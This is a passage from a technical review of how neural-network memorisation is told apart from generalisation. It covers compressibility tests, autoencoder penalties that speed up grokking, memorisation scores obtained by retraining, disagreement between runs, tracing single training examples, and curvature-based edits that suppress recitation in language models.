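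When Collins and colleagues compressed one layer at a time, the network trained on fully random labels was an exception, because its memorisation had moved to earlier layers. An analyst who tested only one layer could therefore misjudge the network that had memorised most. Compressing the last three layers together separated the networks better.

In another 96 networks, trained on the true labels with various settings, the area correlated with the generalisation error at −0.82. The correlation was −0.61 for random ablation, the method of Morcos and colleagues. Ordinary principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers, was also less sensitive to memorisation, because it could restore good accuracy with few patterns even in networks that had memorised.

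Collins and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the most important directions and keeping the rest. This did the most damage to networks trained without random labels, so a network that is robust to random ablation may not be robust to losing its most important directions.

The lookup network can pass the test. For example, 34 training pairs all have the answer 24, and each activates a different unit, so the table of activations looks as complicated as possible. But one of the best approximations with a single pattern gives all 34 units an activation of 1/34 on every pair. Since all these units write to candidate 24, their contributions still add up to 1. The network's outputs don't change, so it gets a perfect score with k = 1. The test relies on memorisation happening some way before the final answer, as it did in the deep image networks.

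### Making a network's activations compressible

If compressible activations go with generalisation, one can ask whether forcing them to be compressible helps a network to generalise. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried this with a second network that they call a unified factored organizer, or UFO. It is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network's training minimises

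task loss + strength × reconstruction error

so it has to get the answers right and keep its activations easy to reconstruct. Sheppard and colleagues rescale the activations before reconstruction, because otherwise the main network could reduce the error simply by making them smaller.

The autoencoder trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best. If it trained on all of them, it might adapt to the irregular ones and remove the pressure on the main network to change them.

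The main test trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97. Each setting had eight runs, and a network had grokked once it first reached 99% held-out accuracy. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to grok. In the fastest version, the autoencoder reconstructed how a single attention connection varied across problems, and the median fell to 8,000 steps, about 12 times faster. Applying the method to the ordinary units was two to three times faster than weight decay alone.

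These are the main network's training steps and exclude the extra work of training the autoencoder. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the UFO settings by trial and error, but fixed weight decay at 0.03 so that the baseline would grok in about 100,000 steps. A more heavily regularised baseline might have been faster; DeMoss and colleagues used a weight decay of 1.

This is still better evidence about cause than the curves of DeMoss and colleagues, which show only that complexity and accuracy change together. Sheppard and colleagues added a penalty while keeping the task and the main network the same, and generalisation came sooner. They did not show that more regular activations were the reason, since a penalty also changes the path that training takes. In one control, they froze the autoencoder at its random starting weights so that it could not learn any regularity. When applied to all the attention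 weights in a layer at once, the frozen autoencoder still reduced the median to 33,000 steps, compared with 13,000 for the trained version. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the bottleneck alone.

Without weight decay, the fastest version with a UFO grokked at a median of 11,000 steps, although two of its eight runs never did. When the autoencoder reconstructed the activity of single ordinary units, only one run in eight grokked within four million steps. So the penalty does not guarantee generalisation. It isn't necessary either, because all eight runs with neither weight decay nor a UFO eventually grokked, at a median of 1.255 million steps. The complex, unpenalised networks of DeMoss and colleagues might therefore have generalised with much longer training.

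Training a network with a UFO on random labels would test more directly whether memorised answers resist this kind of compression. In principle, they could be compressed too. The bottleneck in the division experiments has two dimensions, and Henighan's polygons show that two dimensions can hold any number of separate examples if the numbers are precise enough. The lookup network's 3,831 activity patterns could fit as the corners of a polygon, although ordinary training would be unlikely to find such a precise arrangement.

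How compressible a network's activations are depends on how it computes its outputs as well as on what those outputs are. Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw the same picture of a butterfly with and without a UFO. The pictures were nearly identical, but the units in the successful UFO networks had much more regular activity patterns.

### Compressing a single passage

All these estimates describe a whole network or layer, so they can't tell whether a language model has memorised a particular passage. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a measure for this in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024). An optimiser searches for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the passage exactly. The prompt can be any string of tokens, including nonsense. The adversarial compression ratio is then

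ACR = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt

If a six-token prompt produces a 24-token passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 4. The passage counts as memorised if this ratio is above 1, meaning the prompt is shorter than the passage.

This test is strict for random strings. A model that always picks its most likely next token gives one output per prompt, so Blier and Ollivier's counting argument applies to prompts as it does to programs. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, only about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1 by chance.

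Ordinary text is different because much of it is predictable. A short prompt might make a model count from 1 to 50, which gives a high ratio even if the model has learned a general way to count. A token in a nonsense prompt can also carry far more information than a token of normal prose, up to 15.6 bits if the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If a model needs 4 bits per token to encode a 24-token passage it was not trained on, the passage takes 96 bits, which would fit into seven prompt tokens. A ratio of 3.4 is therefore possible in principle without any memory of the passage, provided that such a prompt happens to make the model produce it. Measuring the ratio for similar passages written after the model's training would show how often this happens in practice.

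The search can also miss memorised text. There are about 10²⁸ possible six-token prompts, so no optimiser can try them all, and any prompt it finds gives only a lower limit on the true ratio. A weak optimiser therefore makes a model appear to have memorised less than it has. Requiring an exact match has a similar effect, since a prompt that makes the model reproduce 23 of the 24 tokens does not count.

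## Held-out data, retraining and comparison between runs

The simplest test for memorisation is to give the network inputs it did not train on and compare its accuracy with guessing. This requires neither the weights nor a scheme for encoding them. It separates the rotation network from the lookup network, which can only guess on held-out pairs.

Held-out accuracy is evidence of generalisation only to the extent that the held-out inputs are new. For example, a table that ignores the order of the two numbers gets about 31% of the held-out pairs right, and an analyst could easily mistake it for a network that has learned some addition. Splitting the held-out pairs by whether their reverse was in training reveals the problem, because accuracy is 100% on pairs whose reverse was in training and below 1% on the rest.

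Photographs have the same problem, though less obviously. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measured how much individual training images help a network classify individual test images. The strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photos taken together, and CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, has many such pairs. A network can classify one of these test images correctly by memorising the matching training image.

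### When nothing is left to hold out

If the training set contains all 12,769 addition pairs, none are left to hold out for testing. A lookup network with 12,769 units and the rotation network both get every pair right, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

A network trained on every possible input does not have to build a lookup table. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) trained two-layer networks on every input pair of a generalised form of modular addition, and each unit ended up with a single frequency. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) trained a network on all pairs modulo 20 and found that it learned its waves one at a time, strongest first. However, that experiment encoded the numbers as a pattern made of three cosine waves, so the waves were already in the input.

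Both results come from looking at the weights. To get behavioural evidence, the analyst has to retrain the network with some pairs left out and test it on those pairs. For addition, if 41 + 96 is left out, 96 + 41 must be left out too.

However, a retrained network can differ from the original. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts, so two networks can add by the same method and still have different weights. Retraining tests what a training procedure tends to produce, and it takes a further inference to conclude that the original network turned out the same way.

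### The memorisation score

Feldman and Zhang apply retraining to one example at a time. The memorisation score of example i is

mem(i) = P(right on i, trained with i) − P(right on i, trained without i)

where the probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. A lookup network always answers 41 + 96 correctly if the pair was in training and otherwise guesses, so the score is 1 − 1/113, or about 0.99. If training reliably produces the rotation procedure either way, the score is 0.

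Measuring this directly is impractical for a large dataset. Reducing the random error of one score to 0.1 takes roughly 100 training runs without that example, or five million runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang therefore train each network on a random 70% of the data and reuse every network to score every example. Suppose six of eight networks had 41 + 96 in their subset. All six answer it correctly, as does one of the two trained without it. The score for 41 + 96 is then 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and the same eight networks can be used to score every other pair.

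The experiments used 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Each CIFAR-100 image was in the training subsets of about 2,800 networks and missing from those of about 1,200, which keeps the random error of its score below 0.02.

Subsampling slightly changes what the score measures. If an image has a near-duplicate in the training set, removing only that image hardly matters, so its exact score is close to 0. With subsampling, the near-duplicate is also missing from about 30% of the networks, and the score can rise to about 0.3.

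On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Images scoring near 0 were typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Removing the images that scored 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. This fits Feldman's theory that memorising rare examples helps with similar new ones.

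Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to measure which training images affect which test images. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised the chance of getting the test image right by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Of those 888, 774 were affected this much by only one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images, but only from 76.06% to 73.52% on the whole test set. An ordinary held-out test would count all the correct answers that depended on those training images as generalisation.

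### Shortcuts that work and one that does not

Retraining takes most of the computation, which can be reduced by training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. When Feldman and Zhang did this, training was 720 times faster, but they found only 38 memorised images in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 for full retraining (both with a threshold of 0.25). The earlier layers had already been trained on every image, including those held out from the last layer. They conclude that most of the memorisation happens before the last layer. The result also means that the test needs a comparison network in which no part has been trained on the example.

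Other shortcuts avoid retraining. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) computed exact scores for 150 CIFAR-100 images and found that the subsampled scores follow them closely, though it warns that the exact scores may be biased because each used a single training run. A substitute based on training iterations needs much less compute and had a correlation of 0.81 with the subsampled scores. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses an example's loss averaged over all training epochs. These measures are good for finding suspicious examples, but they can't replace comparing runs, because an example can be slow to learn for reasons other than memorisation.

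For language models, researchers usually call the score counterfactual memorisation and replace "right or wrong" with the probability the model gives to a text. *TRAP* (2026) points out that whatever a model could learn about the text from the rest of the data cancels out in the subtraction. It also shows that a single pair of models gives an unbiased estimate if each text has an even chance of being in the training set. Unbiased means correct on average, so one pair can still be far off for any particular text.

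### What a score of zero leaves open

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score measures whether a network can classify an example correctly without training on it, not whether the network has stored it. The paper instead measures how accurately a network can predict random labels attached to the training images, and this accuracy did not correlate with the scores.

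The objection is correct for a score of 0, because the score detects only memorisation that the network needs. A network that adds by rotation and also stores a full table of its training pairs scores 0 on all of them, since the rotation procedure still gives the right answer when a row of the table is missing.

A high score can also mislead. Suppose a network learns to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit from two readings. Removing either one leaves too little data to determine the line, so both get a high score even though the network learns a general rule from the pair. The score is much more reliable when many examples support the same rule.

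The size of the subsets matters for the same reason. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on small arithmetic tasks, repeating each experiment with different random seeds. On one task, (a·b + c·d) modulo 10, all ten runs reached at least 70% held-out accuracy with 3,000 training examples, but only four did with 2,000. A memorisation test that trained on 70% of the 3,000 would use 2,100 examples, and many of its networks would fail to find the rule. The scores would look like memorisation, although the networks trained on the full 3,000 had generalised. Checking the held-out accuracy of the retrained networks would reveal this.

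### Do two runs agree on new inputs?

Another approach is to compare two networks' outputs on new inputs, which works even when the correct outputs are unknown. The networks should agree if they have learned the same rule, but they may not if each has only stored the training answers.

Attri and Guth tested this on CIFAR-10 with three groups of 20 networks. One group trained on the true labels, one on random labels, and one on images made of random pixels. Within a group, the data were identical and only the starting weights differed. They measured disagreement on an image with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

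JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

where p_m is the set of class probabilities from network m, p̄ is the average over all M networks, and H is entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. If all 20 networks are certain of "frog", both terms are 0 and so is the divergence. If two networks are certain of each of the ten classes, the average is an even spread and the divergence is at its maximum. It is also 0 if every network gives all ten classes equal probability, so one has to check that the networks are confident before reading a low value as agreement about anything.

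With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but disagreed more on test images as they grew more confident. The contrast was even stronger for networks trained on random pixels, which disagreed on test images about as much as 20 independent, equally confident guessers would. The random-label networks disagreed somewhat less than that, perhaps because they had learned something about natural images, although Attri and Guth don't treat the comparison with independent guessers as a test of independence.

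A network that memorises therefore fills in the rest of its input space in a way that depends on its starting weights. Even so, it may not learn each training example separately, since each image needs fewer presentations when the training set is larger. The curve that Attri and Guth fitted to the number of presentations needed to learn 95% of the set is

t(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of images. The constant a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases.

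The number of presentations needed per example may fall with n because training has a fixed start-up period, rather than because examples share storage. The total number of presentations is a × n + b, and b looks like the length of that period, roughly 75,000 presentations, or about 700 weight updates at the batch size of 108. Its value is nearly the same for all three tasks, which suggests that it has little to do with the labels. If so, the examples share the start-up period but might still be stored separately afterwards. The fit also rests on one run per setting. When the batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset, the advantage of larger sets disappeared for random pixels.

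### Disagreement as an estimate of error

For ordinary labels, the disagreement between two networks can predict their error rate. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data from different starting weights. When trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the networks had an average test error of 33.7%, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on 30.7% of test images. It is surprising that these figures are so close, because two networks with that error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to about 67% of the images.

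Their explanation is calibration, here meaning that the share of networks voting for an answer matches how often that answer is right. Suppose 80% of networks say "cat" for each image in a set of cats and dogs. If the votes are calibrated, 80% of the images are cats. Two random networks disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the images. A single network is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

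Checking calibration requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular and find that calibration worsens as networks disagree more, which is when the estimate is most needed.

Agreement between two runs is not evidence of generalisation if both have learned the same wrong rule. In an extreme case, two copies of the lookup network with the constant −0.5, built from the same training pairs and with the same way of breaking ties, agree on every held-out pair and are wrong on all of them. In trained networks, the more likely cause is a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. If every ship in the training set is on blue water, two networks may both learn to look for blue, and will then both misclassify a ship in dry dock.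 Changing the starting weights doesn't help, because the shortcut is still in the training data. The analyst needs inputs on which the suspected shortcut and the real rule give different answers.

Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret when training only sometimes finds the rule. Ootani repeated 300 runs of addition modulo 10 with the same seeds, changing only the number of processor threads and so the order in which the computer added up rounded numbers. This changed whether the network generalised in 49 runs, though the total number that generalised barely changed (74 against 81). A second run can therefore memorise when the first has learned to add, and we need to compare many runs to learn much about the training procedure.

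### Testing one part of a system

A system can do well on new inputs even if one of its parts has memorised. In Ootani's study, one small network does the two multiplications in (a·b + c·d) modulo 10 and another adds the results. Each network was trained on 80 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. With the better of two weight decay settings, the whole pipeline averaged 89% accuracy on 1,000 held-out inputs, which looks like good generalisation.

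The adder, however, receives only pairs of digits, and most of them were in its training set. Ootani therefore split the pairs that reached the adder by whether they were in that set. In one run, the pipeline's accuracy was 0.97 on pairs from the training set and 0.10 on the others, which is what guessing among ten digits would give, so the adder had memorised its training pairs. In another run, the two figures were 0.98 and 0.99, so the adder had learned to add.

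If the pairs were evenly spread, the memorising adder would still give the pipeline about 80% accuracy on the held-out inputs. Those inputs were new combinations of four digits, but 80% of the pairs were already in the adder's table.

The method works on any system in which the analyst can record the inputs to a part. It is easiest when the parts were trained separately, as here, because each part then has its own training set. Inside a single network, the analyst would first have to run all the training inputs and list the combinations of values that reached the part, then look for new inputs that produce combinations not on the list. Combinations of continuous activations almost never repeat exactly, so the analyst has to count a combination as unseen when it is more than some chosen distance from everything on the list, and the result will depend on that distance.

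### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is out of the question, so researchers try to estimate the effect of single examples from the training process itself. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget!*, do this for Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each training step, they split the change in the loss on a text x into contributions from the sequences in the batch. The contribution of sequence z is

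I(z, x) = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

where u is the part of the weight update that comes from z, and Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the update. The three factors are how sensitive the prediction is, how far z moves the weights, and how well the directions match. A negative contribution means that training on z made x easier to predict.

In theory, these contributions and two terms for the optimiser add up exactly to the change in loss. But the released Pythia checkpoints lack some of the optimiser's records, so Eichin and colleagues left out one of those terms and estimated another quantity. They also inserted each text into a batch at each checkpoint and calculated the effect it would have had, rather than tracing its original occurrences.

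The researchers compared 64 sequences that the final model had memorised with 64 that it had not. A sequence counted as memorised if the model continued its first 32 tokens with exactly the next 32. Training on a sequence nearly always makes it easier to predict, so the useful measure is the strength of this effect. For most of training, the cosine between a sequence and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the data, about 0.25 for memorised sequences that occurred less often, and about 0.18 for those that were not memorised.

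Updates from other training data pointed in the opposite direction to those from the frequently repeated texts and partly undid what the model had stored. This may explain why these texts needed so many repetitions. Other data had little effect on the rarer memorised texts.

A simple classifier using the loss and these measures at step 10,000 predicted with 90.6% accuracy which texts the one-billion-parameter model would end up memorising. Using the loss alone, the accuracy was 84.4%. There were only 128 texts, so the difference is about eight texts.

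*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also works from released checkpoints, and estimates the influence of single 2,048-token sequences in models with up to 12 billion parameters. The method needs no retraining, but such estimates are not guaranteed to match what retraining would show. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) warns that attribution methods can disagree with leave-one-out results, and can mistake random variation between training runs for the effect of an example. Retraining a small model without a few of the examples is a sensible check on these estimates.

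### Cost and access

The table gives the extra training for each test and what the analyst must have.

| Test | Extra training | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | None | Outputs, new inputs with answers, and a way to know they are new |
| Memorisation score | 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100 | Training data and procedure |
| Counterfactual score from one pair | Two runs | Training data and procedure |
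| Disagreement between runs | At least one more run | Training data and procedure, new inputs without answers |
| Seen against unseen inputs for one part | None | The values the part receives, now and in training |
| Tracing through checkpoints | None | Saved weights from during training, and training data |

The methods require vastly different amounts of computation. Feldman and Zhang's reported training times imply about 16,000 GPU-hours for their CIFAR-100 scores and about 800,000 for their ImageNet scores. Attri and Guth trained all 60 of their networks in about four GPU-hours. Tracing avoids retraining but requires gradients for every text, and Eichin and colleagues consider it infeasible for a whole training set.

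Access to the training data is often the tighter limit. As *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, checking whether a model can reproduce a string requires only the model and the string, while a counterfactual score also requires the training data. Without that data, even held-out accuracy is doubtful, because nobody can confirm that an input is new. The best substitute is to write test inputs after training ends and make them different enough that a stored near-duplicate would not help.

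## Removing parts of the weights

An analyst with only one finished network can delete part of it and compare the damage on memorised and new examples, though it is hard to choose which part to delete. Deleting a part that stores answers should harm some training examples without affecting new ones, while deleting part of a general mechanism should harm both. For instance, deleting a unit of the lookup network ruins only one stored answer. In the network that adds by rotation, deleting one of the five frequencies removes the same wave from every pair, whether or not the pair was in training.

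### When the rule is known

Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how their transformer adds, so they could delete exactly that. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding table supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention heads and the ordinary units then multiply these together to get the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

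The output layer compares the result with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

With k = 14, for example, 41 has an angle of 28.7° and 96 has an angle of 321.8°. The first identity gives 0.877 × 0.786 + 0.480 × 0.619 = 0.986, which is the cosine of 350.4°, the angle for 24.

The trained weights match this description closely. For 433 of the 512 units, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activity. The matrix that maps the units to the candidates uses almost only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten directions from the activations, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly at random.

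They turned these ablations into two measures to track throughout training. Both start with a Fourier transform, which writes the network's outputs on all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves in a and b. The restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the constant term and the waves of the five key frequencies, so it is low when the rule alone gives the right answers. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies, so it is low when the network can answer those pairs without the rule. They expected stored answers to be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so that deleting five would affect them little.

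| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | falls suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Training and held-out loss hardly changed in the middle phase, but excluded loss rose, which shows that the network was coming to depend on the rule for pairs it had already memorised. Held-out accuracy jumped only during cleanup. According to the summary of this work in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers hampered the rule until then. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, because the rule needs smaller weights than the stored answers do. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*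 also describes weight decay pruning the unused frequencies in two-layer networks. The fall in compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues measured is consistent with the weight-decay explanation.

In a typical run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose and the network did not generalise. This is a useful check that the measure stays low in a network that memorises, but such a network may still generalise with more training, as Sheppard's division networks did. A network trained on random answers would be a stricter test.

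### The two losses on a lookup network

We can also calculate both measures for the hand-built lookup network. With output weights of 10, deleting the five frequencies raises its loss on the training pairs only from 0.005 to 0.007. The excluded loss therefore correctly indicates that the network doesn't use the rule.

The restricted measure is less reliable, because the analyst's choice of waves can make a lookup network add. A wave in a + b has the same value for every pair with the same sum, so keeping only these waves spreads each stored answer over all the pairs with that sum, including held-out ones. For example, the training pairs with the answer 24 together slightly raise the output for 24 on every pair that adds up to 24. By a rough calculation, the restricted version of the lookup network gets over 90% of the held-out pairs right, even though the full network can only guess at them.

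The restricted *loss* is still about 4.5, close to that of a blind guess, because these contributions are tiny. But with output weights of 1,000, the lookup network would also have a restricted loss close to zero.

Nanda and colleagues also plot the accuracy of their transformer when it is restricted to the key frequencies. They interpret the early improvement in this accuracy as a sign that the network has learned to generalise before it removes the noise. The lookup network shows that this curve would be weak evidence by itself, but their conclusion is sound because the excluded loss rises over the same period. Fitting the waves only to the outputs on held-out pairs would also avoid the problem, because the lookup network outputs only zeros on those pairs.

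An analyst who doesn't know the mechanism can't calculate either measure. The key frequencies differ from run to run, so Nanda and colleagues had to read them off the finished network before calculating either loss for earlier epochs. They mention a version that calculates the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest, but this still assumes that the network uses waves. They describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task. Even a similar task can need a different measure. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the number of dominant frequencies is a good indicator of progress for modular addition, but a measure of the balance between sines and cosines works better for multiplication.

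### Curvature as a guide to what examples share

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, proposed a way to choose what to delete without knowing the mechanism. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method uses curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the weights move a small distance t in some direction and training has reached a minimum, then

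loss(t) ≈ loss(0) + ½κt²

where κ is the curvature in that direction. A direction with high curvature is sharp, and one with a curvature near zero is flat, meaning that a small move hardly matters.

Earlier studies found that the loss on memorised examples has high curvature with respect to the weights. A small change to the weights that store an exact answer can therefore destroy that answer. Those studies calculated curvature for one example at a time, whereas Merullo and colleagues average it over many.

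Averaging curvature over the whole dataset reverses the pattern. Suppose a network has 1,000 training examples, and moving the weights in one direction affects them all, with a curvature of 1 for each, so the average is 1. Moving the weights in another direction affects only one stored exception, with a curvature of 50 for that example and 0 for the other 999, so the average is 0.05. The second direction is 50 times sharper than the first for the exception, but 20 times flatter on average. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove stored examples and leave shared mechanisms in place.

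### From curvature to an edit

Calculating the curvature exactly is impractical for large models, because every pair of weights needs its own entry. A matrix of 128 by 512 has 65,536 weights, so its table of curvatures has 4.3 billion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces this table with two much smaller ones:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

Here A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the list of activations entering the weight matrix, and G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. In the example, A and G have 278,528 entries in total. The method needs no labelled data because it computes the gradients using labels sampled from the model's own predictions. *AI Engram* (2026) explains that the approximation ignores connections between layers and assumes that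 activations and gradients within a layer are independent.

The edit of a weight matrix W then has four steps:

1. Find the main directions of both tables, which are the eigenvectors u_i of G, with strengths λ_i, and v_j of A, with strengths μ_j.
2. Rewrite W in terms of these directions, with coefficients C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j.
3. Rank every combination of an output direction and an input direction by its estimated curvature, λ_iμ_j.
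4. Keep the highest-ranked combinations until they account for a chosen share ρ of the total curvature, set the coefficients of the rest to zero, and convert the result back into a weight matrix.

For example, if the strengths are 4 and 1 for G and 3 and 1 for A, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. With ρ = 60%, only the first combination remains.

The ranking ignores how much the network uses each combination. Under the same approximation, deleting one combination raises the loss by ½λ_iμ_jC_ij², so the edit does not necessarily choose the deletions that raise the loss least. An outside project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, plans to compare the original ranking with one that includes C_ij². The project lists only expected results based on the original paper, so it is not a replication.

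### What the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. They collected the statistics from about 20 million tokens and edited three of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter model, using ρ = 60%. To measure recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of each of 512 famous quotations.

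They compared the edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet (BSN) trains a mask that switches off weights to make the model forget a given set of passages. Singular value decomposition (SVD) deletes the weakest directions of a weight matrix without using curvature. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
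|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

BSN worked well on the type of passage it had trained on, but much less well on the quotations. The curvature edit suppressed both, so the passages and the quotations must depend on some of the same flat directions. However, SVD did about as well as the curvature edit, with slightly lower perplexity, so the evidence from this model that curvature itself matters is weak. The evidence is stronger in the model with 1 billion parameters, where the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotations and SVD left 39.6%, at similar perplexity.

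Merullo and colleagues got clearer results from an image network because they knew which labels it had to memorise. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. Before the curvature edit, the network predicted the random label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it predicted the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, compared with 58.9% for the true label after an SVD edit. Validation accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit. A network trained without random labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

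The edit affected some of the language model's other abilities much more than others. The model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on tests of logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer. It kept only 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66–74% in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On one problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

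### A flat direction can hold a rule

Low average curvature indicates that few examples depend on a direction. This does not prove memorisation, and neither does the rare use of components in Bushnaq's language model. Merullo and colleagues warn that the flat directions could contain "precise and sophisticated structure", and they do not claim to know whether the edited model lost stored sums or a delicate method of calculation. Other researchers think language models do arithmetic with many heuristics, which would not exactly fit either description.

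Facts that appear more often in the training data seem more likely to survive the edit. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%, even though both kinds of fact have to be stored. The edited model also still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, perhaps because so many training documents contain it.

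To find out what a flat direction holds, an analyst has to delete it and compare how much accuracy falls on training examples and on new examples of the same type. If accuracy falls as much on new sums as on sums from the training data, the direction contains something general. The simplest arithmetic test that Merullo and colleagues used, with two-digit numbers, can't provide this comparison because the training data probably includes most such sums.

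An analyst can use curvature to rank the parts of a network that contains both shared and unshared directions, but the ranking doesn't show whether the top-ranked parts are general. In the lookup network, each unit serves one training pair, so the weights that carry the stored answers all have the same average curvature and tie in the ranking. An edit that broke the tie one unit at a time and kept 60% of the curvature would delete 1,532 units and their answers. This would look like a successful removal of memorised data, but the remaining 2,299 units would still be a lookup table.

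The method also needs some examples already known to be memorised. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers and the value of ρ by testing different settings on passages they knew the model had memorised. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the method "not yet mature" and says it may miss some memorised text. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the edit removes memories completely, since further training could bring them back.

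### Where the separation fails

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (October 2026) independently tested the idea without the K-FAC approximation in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They trained a small image network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, and calculated the exact table F for each layer. They then kept only the k directions with the highest curvature in one layer.

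In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on the photographs, while the network got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together over the whole range of k, so testing only that layer would have shown no sign of the memorised images.

The result also depended on which data they used to calculate the curvature. In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. When they calculated the curvature from only the correctly labelled images, the directions with the highest curvature favoured the true task, both in the first layer and in a late convolutional layer. When they included the mislabelled images, the separation in the late layer was weaker. Ranking the directions of all layers together gave a clear separation with the correctly labelled images but not with the full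 training set.

This is a problem when the test is used to find which examples a network has memorised, because separating out the clean images requires already knowing that. Held-out images might work instead, since the calculation needs no labels and the network can't have memorised the labels of images it wasn't trained on.

Bernstein and colleagues found a similar split in a small transformer that predicts the next value from a few pairs of numbers related by a hidden linear rule. The network was trained on a limited set of rules. It first learned to infer unfamiliar rules, then lost some of this ability as it memorised the training set. Deleting flat directions from the ordinary units of its second block recovered about half of the lost ability and made the network worse on the memorised rules. The same edit to the block's attention heads only made performance worse. The recovery is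 stronger evidence than a fall in recitation, because the network improved on rules it had never trained on.

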